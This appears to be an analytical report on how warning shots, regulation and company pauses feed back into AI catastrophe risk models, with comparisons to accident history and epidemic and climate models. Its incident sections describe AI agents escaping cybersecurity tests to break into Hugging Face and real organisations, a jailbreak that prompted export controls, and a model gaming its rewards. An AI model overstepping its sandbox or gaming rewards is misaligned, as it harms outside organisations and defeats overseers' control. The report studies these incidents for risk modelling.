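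Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves as the end of the game approached. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its most advanced AI. In the few games where players agreed to slow down, at least one party usually broke the agreement. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the chance to wait for safety reasons, and no team took it.

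Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe instability near the end of games as common and good outcomes as almost always requiring coordination, but they don't count how many games ended badly. Even an exact count wouldn't give a probability of catastrophe, because the designers built some of the results into the rules. They made AI progress faster than they expected it to in reality, and let companies get ahead of any government that didn't act in advance. Dice usually determined whether the final AI was safe, so the frequency of disasters partly reflects the odds the facilitators chose.

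The games were not independent samples. The facilitators had designed the exercise and shared lessons with each other. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, many with an interest in AI risk.

If the games were independent, 43 games without a delay would suggest that the chance of a delay is below about 7% per game. But teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting could no longer benefit them. Real companies expect to exist next year, and Anthropic's delay of its next training run shows that they sometimes slow down.

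The exercise is more useful for finding actions that modellers forgot. A team in the Armstrong model can only choose how careful to be, while players in the exercise stole and sabotaged rivals' research and secretly broke treaties. Each of these actions could become a new variable or arrow in a risk model, with its probability estimated from other evidence.

### Invented payoffs, imitation and too few actors

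One objection to the mathematical models is that their payoffs are assumptions. Han and colleagues reply that data on an AI race don't exist yet, and that a model can still show which conditions lead to which outcome. This reply is convincing for a result such as p > 1 − 1/s, since readers can insert their own numbers. It is less convincing for a simulation that gives opposite results at enforcement costs of 0.5 and 5, because nobody knows which cost is closer to reality.

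Imitation is also an odd way to model companies that employ strategists. Alalawi and colleagues defend it because it doesn't require players to be fully rational or perfectly informed. The teams in the Armstrong model calculate their best strategies and still skimp on safety, so racing doesn't depend on assuming imitation. But imitation can't represent learning about catastrophe. In the evolutionary models, developers compare average payoffs that already include the chance of disaster, as if they had watched many races end. Real developers can't learn that average from a catastrophe that happens once and leaves no one to copy.

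The exercise run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues has a small number of actors. They tried adding other teams to early versions, but teams that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern those who did had little effect on the outcome. The researchers concede that, by focusing on large companies, they missed the start-ups that went on to lead the field.

### From a game to a transition table

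A dynamic Bayesian network requires the probability that developers' behaviour changes from one period to the next. A modeller can get this from a game by using its switching probabilities, not just its long-run result. Evolutionary models often report the long-run share of each behaviour, which is an equilibrium and has the same drawbacks as other equilibria when the risk is irreversible.

The calculation can follow the method of Han and colleagues. Suppose there are five developers who all behave in the same way, and each year one of them tries the alternative. The others compare payoffs and imitate until all five agree again. If d₁ to d₄ are the payoff advantages of the new behaviour when one to four developers have adopted it, and β is the strength of imitation, the probability that it takes over is

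1 / (1 + e^(−βd₁) + e^(−β(d₁+d₂)) + e^(−β(d₁+d₂+d₃)) + e^(−β(d₁+d₂+d₃+d₄))).

Take the short race with s = 1.5, let the payoff when everyone is safe be 1, and set β = 1. Suppose developers put the chance of a setback from unsafe work at 60%, and a warning shot raises their estimate to 90%. The formula gives this transition table:

| | Safe developers become unsafe | Unsafe developers become safe |
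|---|---|---|
| Before a warning shot | 44% | 4% |
| After a warning shot | 12% | 20% |

In the network, developers' behaviour each year depends on their behaviour the year before and on whether there has been a warning shot, and it determines that year's hazard. With the hazards used earlier, 5% for unsafe periods and 1% for safe ones, and developers who start out unsafe, the five-year risk is 21.8% without a warning shot. If a warning shot happens just before the first year and developers remember it, the risk is 17.6%, even without government action.

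The modeller can derive the four probabilities from the game instead of guessing them directly, but must still supply the payoffs, the strength of imitation and how often a developer tries something new. If developers reconsider their approach twice a year instead of once, the game predicts faster change. The estimates also depend on how much a warning shot changes developers' beliefs, which is another input to the game.

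## What real incidents show about regulatory response

Modeling a warning shot requires estimates of how likely it is to bring a response, how long that response takes, and whether the response raises or lowers the danger. Accidents in other industries provide some evidence, because historians can measure what followed them. AI's own record is short, and most of it dates from 2026.

### Which events lead to action

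Advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development posted an analysis on a forum in 2026 that sets out what a successful warning shot would require. The event has to be likely to happen at all, and early enough for a response to matter. It has to be visceral, so that it makes a strong impression. It has to be sudden, because people get used to gradual change, and unexpected, because an event that everyone predicted changes few minds. People have to attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly, and turn against AI development instead of demanding more of it. Finally, somebody needs a suitable policy ready, though the analysis doesn't grade events on this condition. Its assessment of five candidates is mostly discouraging:

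| Candidate event | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that AI helped to cause | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI, and governments may want more AI for medicine |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Secret and gradual, and armed forces like the results |
| Armed robots policing or fighting civilians | Visceral | Gradual, and people may blame the police or the robots' makers |
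| Much better drone software | Could impress security officials | May attract more military investment |
| AI cyberattack on essential services | Plausible and visible | People already expect such attacks, and may respond by buying AI for defence |

The analysis concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, so governments shouldn't wait for one. "Adequate" here means enough to prevent a disaster from superintelligence, so a weaker response would count as a failure even if it halved the hazard.

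The conditions for a successful warning shot aren't independent, since sudden events are often unexpected too, and they aren't all necessary, since governments sometimes act when several of them fail. A modeller therefore shouldn't multiply their probabilities together, which would give only 8% for seven conditions with a 70% chance each.

Political scientists call such events "focusing events". In the 1990s, Thomas Birkland defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that policymakers and the public learn about at the same time. He found that they changed policy more where an organised group was ready to use them. Earthquake scientists and engineers had measures to promote after each earthquake, while hurricane protection had no comparable lobby. John Kingdon had earlier described a "policy window", a short period when a recognised problem,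 a finished proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. If Birkland and Kingdon are right, the response variable needs a parent for preparation as well as one for the severity of the incident.

### What followed accidents in other industries

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission reported after seven months, the industry founded its own safety institute after nine, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a consolidated list of required changes after twenty. US reactors averaged roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. The new rules probably contributed to the decline, but operators also gained experience and had a financial incentive to keep reactors running, so the figures don't isolate the effect of regulation.

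After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, having argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s. The Act required tankers to have double hulls but gave owners until 2015 to retire the last single-hulled ships, so the full protection came almost 26 years after the spill. Congress took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed financial regulation, after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

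Congress took 17 months to pass legislation after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months continued, the tasks that AI can complete would become about 26 times as long in that time, and a legislature that moved as fast as Congress did would be responding to systems that developers had already replaced.

The Three Mile Island accident also had a precursor. In September 1977, 18 months earlier, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse incident is famous only because of the accident that followed.

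### Export controls in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, a document that Amazon shared with the government reportedly triggered the order. The document detailed a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and raised White House fears about Chinese access to Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the government had never before applied export controls to AI models in this way. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and to comply the company cut off every customer.

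The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 although no public disaster had happened. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

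This case fits the forum's criteria poorly. The response was drastic even though the trigger was neither visceral nor public and caused no backlash. The criteria describe how an event moves public opinion and then a legislature, but a few officials with emergency powers can act on a confidential report.

Regulators can also change their minds quickly. The department first let selected partners use the models again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 after the reversal. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it wasn't clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

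The catastrophe example in the dynamic network assumed that strict rules stay in force permanently. If they instead cut the hazard to a fifth for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, an annual risk of 5% would fall only to about 4.8%. A model with yearly periods would either omit the episode or count it as a whole year of strict rules, so the model needs shorter periods and a probability that rules loosen again.

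The end of the controls didn't necessarily return policy to where it had been. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as DW reported. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that an executive order offering "voluntary" testing had actually created a system of advance approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that officials reportedly completed the framework in August but kept it secret. Six months before the June order, the same administration had issued an order to discourage states from regulating AI (Morrison Foerster, 2025), so federal policy had changed direction without any new law from Congress.

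Saif Khan, an adviser in the previous administration, blamed the improvised response on a lack of preparation. According to PYMNTS, he said officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. Khan served a rival administration, but his explanation fits Kingdon's account. When officials have no finished proposal, they use whatever legal power they already have, even if it suits the problem badly.

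### AI agents that got out of their tests

The next incidents came from AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's agents found ways onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six, in three separate incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations through an internet connection that nobody had meant to leave open. These are the main dates, from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

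| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First known unauthorised activity | 12 May | April |
| Company recognises the breach | 19–20 July | 23–24 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |

OpenAI took about ten weeks to recognise the problem and Anthropic took about three months, while disclosure then took days. An OpenAI team had seen some of the agents' forbidden communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

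Both companies responded quickly once they understood what had happened. OpenAI stopped the tests and, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then the UK government's AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of its own tests.

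Governments have been slower to respond. On 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Union's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act. It found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the requests public on 14 October, 12 weeks after the disclosure. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

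The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and the breaches happened during testing. According to Stanciuc's account, the breaches could still be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far. If the exemption holds, the European feedback loop does not cover testing, where the summer's incidents occurred, and an investigation may end without changing how companies test their models.

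American states have tried to shorten the lag with reporting deadlines. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. These deadlines start only once a company knows about an incident. Even if both laws covered an event like Anthropic's, cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would save at most 12 days, while about three months passed before anyone noticed the event. A duty to monitor tests would address that longer delay. On a panel about the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory reporting together with powers to investigate and visibility into companies' internal use of AI.

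### Company policies as rules in a loop

Many developers have "if-then" policies. If a model reaches some dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues. This is the simplest form of adaptive governance, with a test result as the trigger, and it can work before anything goes wrong. In August OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might cross the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had slowed one of its own models for that reason before.

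A company can change a safety policy it wrote for itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next danger level. In February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other developers do, and more ambitious industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

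In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a political climate opposed to regulation. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but this mostly hadn't happened. Government inaction therefore contributed to looser company rules. A risk model that treats company and government responses as independent would omit this link and overstate the chance that at least one of them responds.

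thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers consider the change a broken commitment. Anthropic's argument about rivals has some force, since a lone pause may achieve little. But it applies in every close race, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close.

The policy still commits Anthropic to following its stricter recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If there are three such developers and each complies independently with probability 0.8, the chance that all three comply is only about 51%. If every company adopts the same condition, the situation is stable both when all of them follow the strict rules and when none does. If none does, that will not change until one company goes first or an outside body can verify that they are all moving together. Anthropic now calls for a verifiable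 mechanism of that kind.

Anthropic changed its policy seven times between September 2023 and May 2026, which is often enough to matter in a forecast. If each revision had a 10% chance of removing a given commitment, that commitment would have a 48% chance of surviving all seven.

The company loosened its published policy in 2026 but often acted more strictly. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The summer pauses followed, and in November it delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, a measure worth only a few days in the AI Futures Model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted this delay. A modeller who inferred strictness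 from the published policy alone would record 2026 as a year of loosening and miss the tightening that a count of pauses would show.

A weakness of voluntary pauses is that the company also decides when they end. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed to market pressure as one influence on how long they last. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which gives a company under pressure a reason to cut back on safeguards once memories of the incident fade.

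### Responses that increase the danger

A strong response can go in the wrong direction. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Congress passed a large education act to catch up, and by 1959 it had tripled the National Science Foundation's budget. Sputnik was highly effective as a focusing event, but it led to a race rather than restraint. An AI incident that made a foreign rival look strong could have the same effect.

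In the catastrophe example, the five-period risk is 22.6% if nobody reacts to incidents. If society is certain to respond to the first incident, but is equally likely to adopt strict rules or start a race, the risk falls only to 21.4%.

The June order was a milder case of a security response that missed part of the danger. It restricted who could use two models because of worries about foreign powers. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) places it among wider efforts to keep advanced AI from Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Such controls might slow misuse, but they don't stop an agent from breaking out of its developer's tests.

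Punishment can encourage concealment. Much of what the European inquiries concern is known because OpenAI and Anthropic looked for it and published it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. A company that expects to be fined for what it discloses has a reason to search less thoroughly. Suppose ten incidents happen every year and companies report six. If heavier fines reduce reports to three without preventing any incidents, a regulator who counts reports will conclude that incidents have halved. Rules that punish companies for failing to look for incidents, and go easier on those that report promptly, would weaken this incentive.

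Habituation also affects the response, because each report of an incident makes the next less surprising. Meta reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, after similar reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If every incident has a 30% chance of prompting new rules, five incidents have an 83% chance of doing so. If that chance instead shrinks by a fifth after each incident that prompts none, the total falls to 68%. Grievance could also build up, an assumption in the system dynamics model of pausing AI, and make the fifth incident more likely to prompt rules than the first. The AI record is too short to tell which effect is stronger.

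Companies also influence the response by supplying the evidence regulators act on. Amazon, whose report reportedly led to the June order, has invested in Anthropic and sells its own AI models. Nothing in the public record shows that it acted from a commercial motive, and governments need technical information from companies. But businesses that gain or lose from the result can affect whether officials learn of an incident and how serious it looks to them. A network therefore needs an arrow from commercial interests to what regulators observe, in addition to the lobbying arrow from commercial interests to the rules.

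### Estimating from a handful of cases

The summer's breaches are not independent cases. Anthropic looked for its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and the European requests cover both companies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. It is safer to count two episodes in 2026: the June jailbreak, which led to binding government action, and the escapes from testing, which so far have not.

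One of the two episodes led to a binding response. If every response probability is considered equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is 50%, with a 90% range from 14% to 86%. There is about a 9% chance that the true probability is above 82%, the level at which a warning shot became good news in the two-world example. This comparison is generous, because the example also required the response to cut the hazard to a fifth, and nobody has shown that the June order had an effect that large.

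The record is also biased towards incidents that got a response. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) comes from a public incident monitor, which can list only events that somebody has made public. Suppose only 20% of incidents lead to a response, and the record includes all of these but only a quarter of the rest. Then half of the recorded incidents will have led to a response. Collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't correct this error. Random audits of test records could, because they would find incidents whether or not anyone had reacted. Anthropic's review is a rare example of such a search, although it covered only one company and one type of test.

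Some responses that seem to be missing may also just be late. Suppose the summer's breaches have an even chance of eventually leading to a new law, and that such laws take 18 months on average, with the same chance of passing in any month. Only 22% of such laws would have passed in the four and a half months since OpenAI's disclosure, so seeing no law yet should lower the estimate only from 50% to 44%.

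The strength of a response is harder to estimate than its timing, but companies can test some measures directly. OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure during the kind of evaluation that went wrong. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. This result gives little information about other kinds of failure, and a modeller who applied the same factor to the hazard of catastrophe would be assuming that future failures will resemble this one.

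Forecasts and surveys could supplement the record if their questions are about specific responses. Polls on how much people worry about AI measure only one of the steps between an incident and a rule. It would be more useful to ask whether a legislature would pass a binding law within a year of an AI cyberattack that cut off power to a million people. Nobody can score the answers unless such an attack happens, but forecasters can build a track record on smaller questions, such as whether the Commission will open formal proceedings by the end of January. Agreement among forecasters would still be weaker evidence than it looks if they have all studied the same two episodes.

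## Epidemic and climate models that added human response

Based on two episodes in 2026, the chance that an AI incident brings a binding response could be anywhere between about 14% and 86%. Epidemiologists and climate scientists have worked on the same modelling problem with far more data. People avoid each other when a disease is killing their neighbours, and governments may tax carbon after enough hot summers, so a forecast that assumes behaviour won't change can be badly wrong. Some modellers in both fields included these reactions in their models and could compare at least part of the results with what happened.

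### Infection equations in which people react to deaths

The SEIR model, a standard model of epidemics, tracks the shares of the population that are susceptible (S), exposed but not yet infectious (E), infectious (I) and recovered (R). With D for the share that has died, the equations are

S′ = −βSI

E′ = βSI − μE

I′ = μE − γI

R′ = (1 − f)γI

D′ = fγI

β is the transmission rate, μ and γ are the rates at which people become infectious and stop being infectious, and f is the share of infections that are fatal. At the start, each case infects R₀ = β/γ other people. Infections peak once, when the susceptible share of the population falls to 1/R₀. If R₀ is 3 and 1% of infections are fatal, a population of 10 million loses more than 3,000 people on the worst day and about 94,000 in total.

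Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, let people respond by replacing β with

β / (1 + (δ/δc)^k),

where δ is the current death rate, δc is the death rate at which people halve transmission, and k sets how abruptly they react. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections stop growing when

δ = δc × (R₀ − 1)^(1/k).

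With δc at 50 deaths a day and k = 2, that is about 71 deaths a day. When deaths fall below this level, people relax and infections grow, and when deaths rise above it, people cut their contacts. This balancing loop turns the peak into a plateau, which declines only as people slowly become immune. By the same formula, adjusted for immunity, about 57 people would still be dying each day a year later, and 77% of the population would not yet have had the disease. Doubling R₀ would raise the initial plateau from 71 to 112 deaths a day. If the public tolerated twice as many deaths, the initial plateau would double.

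Repeated waves come from the delay between infection and death. Because deaths reflect infections from weeks earlier, people stay cautious after infections have fallen, then relax and don't react to the next rise until deaths increase. Weitz and colleagues varied the average hospital stay before death from 7 to 28 days and found that longer stays produced larger swings. If people respond to total deaths so far instead of the current rate, their caution never fades and deaths drop quickly after the peak.

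The simplest version of the model implies that people go out least when deaths peak, but Google's mobility data for 17 US states in spring 2020 showed that in most of them people had started moving around more before the peak. Weitz and colleagues then added fatigue, which leads people to go out again, and a lasting reduction in the risk per contact, for instance from masks. The revised model reproduced the pattern, but they had added these features after seeing the mismatch, and they call the result a proof of concept.

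### Errors from leaving behaviour out

*Systematic biases in disease forecasting* (Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz) simulated outbreaks with and without behaviour change. Infections spread at almost the same speed at first, but far fewer people caught the disease in the end when the population reduced its contacts. Early data are therefore little help in predicting the response that will later determine the outbreak's size.

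They also tested whether frequent updating could make up for leaving behaviour out of the model, using a Kalman filter, a standard method of correcting a model as observations arrive. When the simulated population changed its behaviour, the simple model's forecasts stayed poor despite repeated corrections, while the model with behaviour recovered from its initial errors. Analysts who keep a static AI risk model and re-estimate it often may have the same problem, because new data can correct the model's numbers without adding the missing arrow. But the simulated population was designed to respond, so the experiment can't measure how much real people respond.

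In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted four models to real deaths from 19 US states and Washington, DC, between March and July 2020. One model had constant transmission, and in the other three transmission fell as deaths rose. Each of these three fitted better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places. Compared with one of the three, the constant model gave a lower R₀ in every place, by a median of 1.26, but predicted more infections in every place, by a median of 3 percentage points.

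The two errors have the same cause. A model with constant transmission has to fit both the fast early growth and the later slowdown with a single rate, which is too low for the start. The model also doesn't include caution, so it can fit the slowdown only through immunity, which requires many infections. Pant and colleagues confirmed both errors on artificial data with known answers. They also proved that, for any given R₀, an epidemic in which people reduce transmission in response to deaths is never larger than one in which they don't.

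The behavioural models' better fit to real deaths is weaker evidence than it looks, because each had an extra parameter to adjust. Pant and colleagues also left out places where deaths levelled off instead of falling, except in a sensitivity check, so their main test largely omits the plateaus that Weitz and colleagues wanted to explain. In New York, people changed their behaviour drastically, but deaths rose and fell fairly symmetrically and the constant model fitted them better. Deaths alone can't show whether a steep decline happened because people hardly reacted or because they reacted very quickly.

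### Estimating how strongly people respond

Epidemic modellers had many theories of behaviour before they had much data. Verelst, Willem and Beutels (2016), in *Behavioural change models for infectious disease transmission*, found 178 papers from 2010 to 2015 that used such models. Depending on the model, people react to information about the disease, weigh costs and benefits, copy their neighbours or respond once some threshold is crossed. Many of the older models had not been tested empirically when COVID-19 arrived, and AI risk models with feedback are at about the same stage now.

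Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared three ways of modelling behaviour in nine places, including London, Jakarta and Bogotá. The first takes changes in contact from mobility data. The second moves people into a separate cautious group, and the third lowers the infection rate as reported deaths rise. After a penalty for free parameters, the mobility model ranked best in five places and the cautious-group model in four. In four-week forecasts of data not used for fitting, the other two models, which generate behaviour from the epidemic itself, often did as well as the mobility model or better. All three models include behaviour, so the comparison doesn't measure how much including it helps.

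Models that fit past deaths equally well can give different estimates of how contagious a disease is. For Santiago de Chile, the mobility model and the cautious-group model had almost the same average error, but the first estimated R₀ at 4.2 and the second at 1.9. In a simple epidemic model, an R₀ of 4.2 means that infections start to decline once 76% of people are immune, even if people take no precautions. With an R₀ of 1.9, the threshold is 47%. A government deciding whether to lift restrictions would need to know which estimate is right, and the fit to past deaths would hardly help.

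More data from the same wave may not solve this. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, generated artificial epidemics and tried to recover the behaviour they had built in. When the data covered only the first wave, their estimates were biased even with accurate disease data and the right model. The public's reaction lagged by about the length of a wave, so data from a single wave captured too little of it.

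The response also changes over time. The dissertation *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* finds that people's sensitivity to the epidemic shifted with total deaths, vaccination, fatigue and what they had come to regard as normal. Forecasts can also change behaviour. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* describes how a prediction of a high peak can motivate measures that lower the peak, and a milder forecast then encourages people to relax.

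Even so, researchers who compared long-term COVID forecasts recommend including human response. According to UConn Today's *Human Behavior is Key to Building a Better Long-term COVID Forecast*, few of the models submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included changes in behaviour in response to the disease. Rahmandad, one of the researchers, advises starting with a simple model and adding behavioural response before other complications.

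A newer approach uses a language model to predict how people would behave. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to generate contact patterns for four-week forecasts from 13 dates in autumn 2020, and withheld later hospital admissions. But GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and its training data probably include accounts of what people did that autumn. Accurate forecasts of past epidemics would therefore be weak evidence that the approach works for new ones. Using a language model to predict how governments reacted to past accidents would raise the same problem.

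### Climate models that include the public

Climate scientists usually take future emissions from scenarios fixed in advance. *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change* (Beckage, Gross and colleagues, 2018) instead connects the climate model C-ROADS to a model of human behaviour. In the combined model, warming brings more extreme heat events, people remember these events for a while, and their sense of risk affects emissions. The effect depends on whether people think others approve of cutting emissions and whether they feel able to do it.

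C-ROADS projected 4.9°C of warming by 2100 without the behavioural part. Adding it gave between 3.4°C and 6.2°C across 766,656 combinations of assumptions. This 2.8°C spread was nearly as large as the 3.5°C spread from uncertainty about how the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Warming could exceed the original projection because people who feel able to change their behaviour may increase their emissions if social norms favour doing so.

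Warming depended heavily on whether people's changes lasted. If people only made easily reversed changes, such as driving less, warming stayed between 4.8°C and 5.0°C. The full 3.4–6.2°C range came from changes that accumulate, such as insulating homes or passing regulations. The shape of the response to extreme events also mattered, because a public that reacts strongly to the first few events can change the outcome much more than one that waits until they are common.

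Beckage and colleagues varied the strength of the response instead of estimating it from data, so their range shows what the model can produce but not how likely each result is. The range also depends partly on limits they imposed. They assumed that behaviour couldn't push annual carbon dioxide emissions below 20 billion tonnes, and removing that floor lowered the coolest result by 0.6°C.

Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, added politics and used data to narrow the assumptions. Their model has eight feedback processes. For example, people adopt the opinions of those around them, a new law can change what people regard as normal, and clean technology gets cheaper as more of it is built. Policy can also create interest groups that lobby for more of it or provoke opponents who block it. The 100,000 runs fell into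 five groups:

| Group | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100 | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48% | 2.3°C | Few unusual assumptions |
| Aggressive action | 28% | 1.8°C | Support spreads fast and technology works well |
| Technical challenges | 18% | 3.0°C | Similar policy, but technology stays expensive |
| Delayed recognition | 4% | 3.1°C | People get used to warming and politics is slow |
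| Little and late | 2% | 3.6°C | Divided public and unresponsive politics |

The comparison projection, with no climate policy, reaches 3.9°C. The five groups average about 2.3°C when weighted by their frequency, so including the response lowers the projection by roughly 1.6°C. But most of that difference probably comes from having any climate policy at all, and a modeller could also set a sensible policy in advance. In the modal path, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are about 38 billion tonnes in 2030 and 30 billion in 2050, if fossil fuels account for 90% of the total. Moore and colleagues compare these figures with separate estimates based on current policies and pledges, which give 30–36 billion tonnes for 2030 and 23–40 billion for 2050. Modelling the feedbacks also helps explain what could move the world off that path, such as technology that stays expensive or a political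 system that ignores public opinion.

### What the climate data could and couldn't test

Moore and colleagues started the model in 2013 and gave more weight to assumptions that reproduced public opinion and carbon prices in nine rich countries up to 2020. They used the effect of Sweden's carbon tax to narrow the range of two more parameters. They then left out one year at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error was $2.50 for the carbon price and 5.4 percentage points for the share of people neutral about or opposed to climate policy.

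Predicting a missing year is a real test, but it is easier than forecasting to 2100. For example, the model that predicts 2017 has already been tuned to 2016 and 2018. Moore and colleagues used seven years of opinion and price data to constrain nine parameters, and drew another 11 from assumed ranges because they had no such data for them. Each run also keeps its parameters fixed until 2100, so it cannot represent reforms that make a political system more responsive.

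Even this small amount of data changed some conclusions. With hand-picked assumptions, supporters who cut their own emissions could persuade enough others to tip the whole world towards zero emissions, but the conditions for this were rare once the model was fitted to data. The data also suggested that people's experience of the weather had a relatively small effect on their opinions, although that link drives the whole loop in the model by Beckage and colleagues.

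### How the evidence for AI differs

| | Epidemics | Climate | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that prompts a response | Deaths, counted daily in many places | Weather, recorded every year | A few incidents, many found only by the companies involved |
| Measure of the response | Mobility data | Opinion surveys and carbon prices | Orders, laws and pauses, with no common scale |
| Stability of the underlying process | Much the same virus throughout the first wave | Stable physics, changing technology | New and more capable systems every few months |
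| When forecasts meet the outcome | Within weeks | Partly each year, fully in 2100 | Possibly never, or once |

The shortage of incidents is the easiest difference to quantify. It would take nearly 70 independent incidents to narrow the 90% range for the probability of a response to between 40% and 60%, and there were two episodes in 2026. Those incidents would also have to be comparable. Pant and colleagues fitted four months of deaths from a virus that changed little. In four months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would more than double at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, so the first and last incidents could involve quite different dangers.

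In an epidemic, people react to the same deaths that the modeller wants to predict. Someone modelling AI risk has to assume that governments' reactions to minor incidents indicate how they would react to serious ones, and that measures which prevent minor incidents also prevent catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe provides little evidence about whether these assumptions hold. Ten years without one are only about 1.5 times as likely if the annual hazard is 1% as if it is 5%. Someone who initially considered the two hazards equally likely would still give the 5% hazard a 40% chance after that decade.

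The bias that Pant and colleagues found could easily occur with AI. In the dynamic network of incidents and rules, the probability of an incident settles at 44% per period, but it would be 70% if the rules were always lax. An analyst who ignored the rules and fitted a constant rate to the later record would get 44% and underestimate the danger of abolishing them. If the analyst fitted the early, lax period instead, they would get 70% and overestimate how many incidents would occur once the rules tightened in response.

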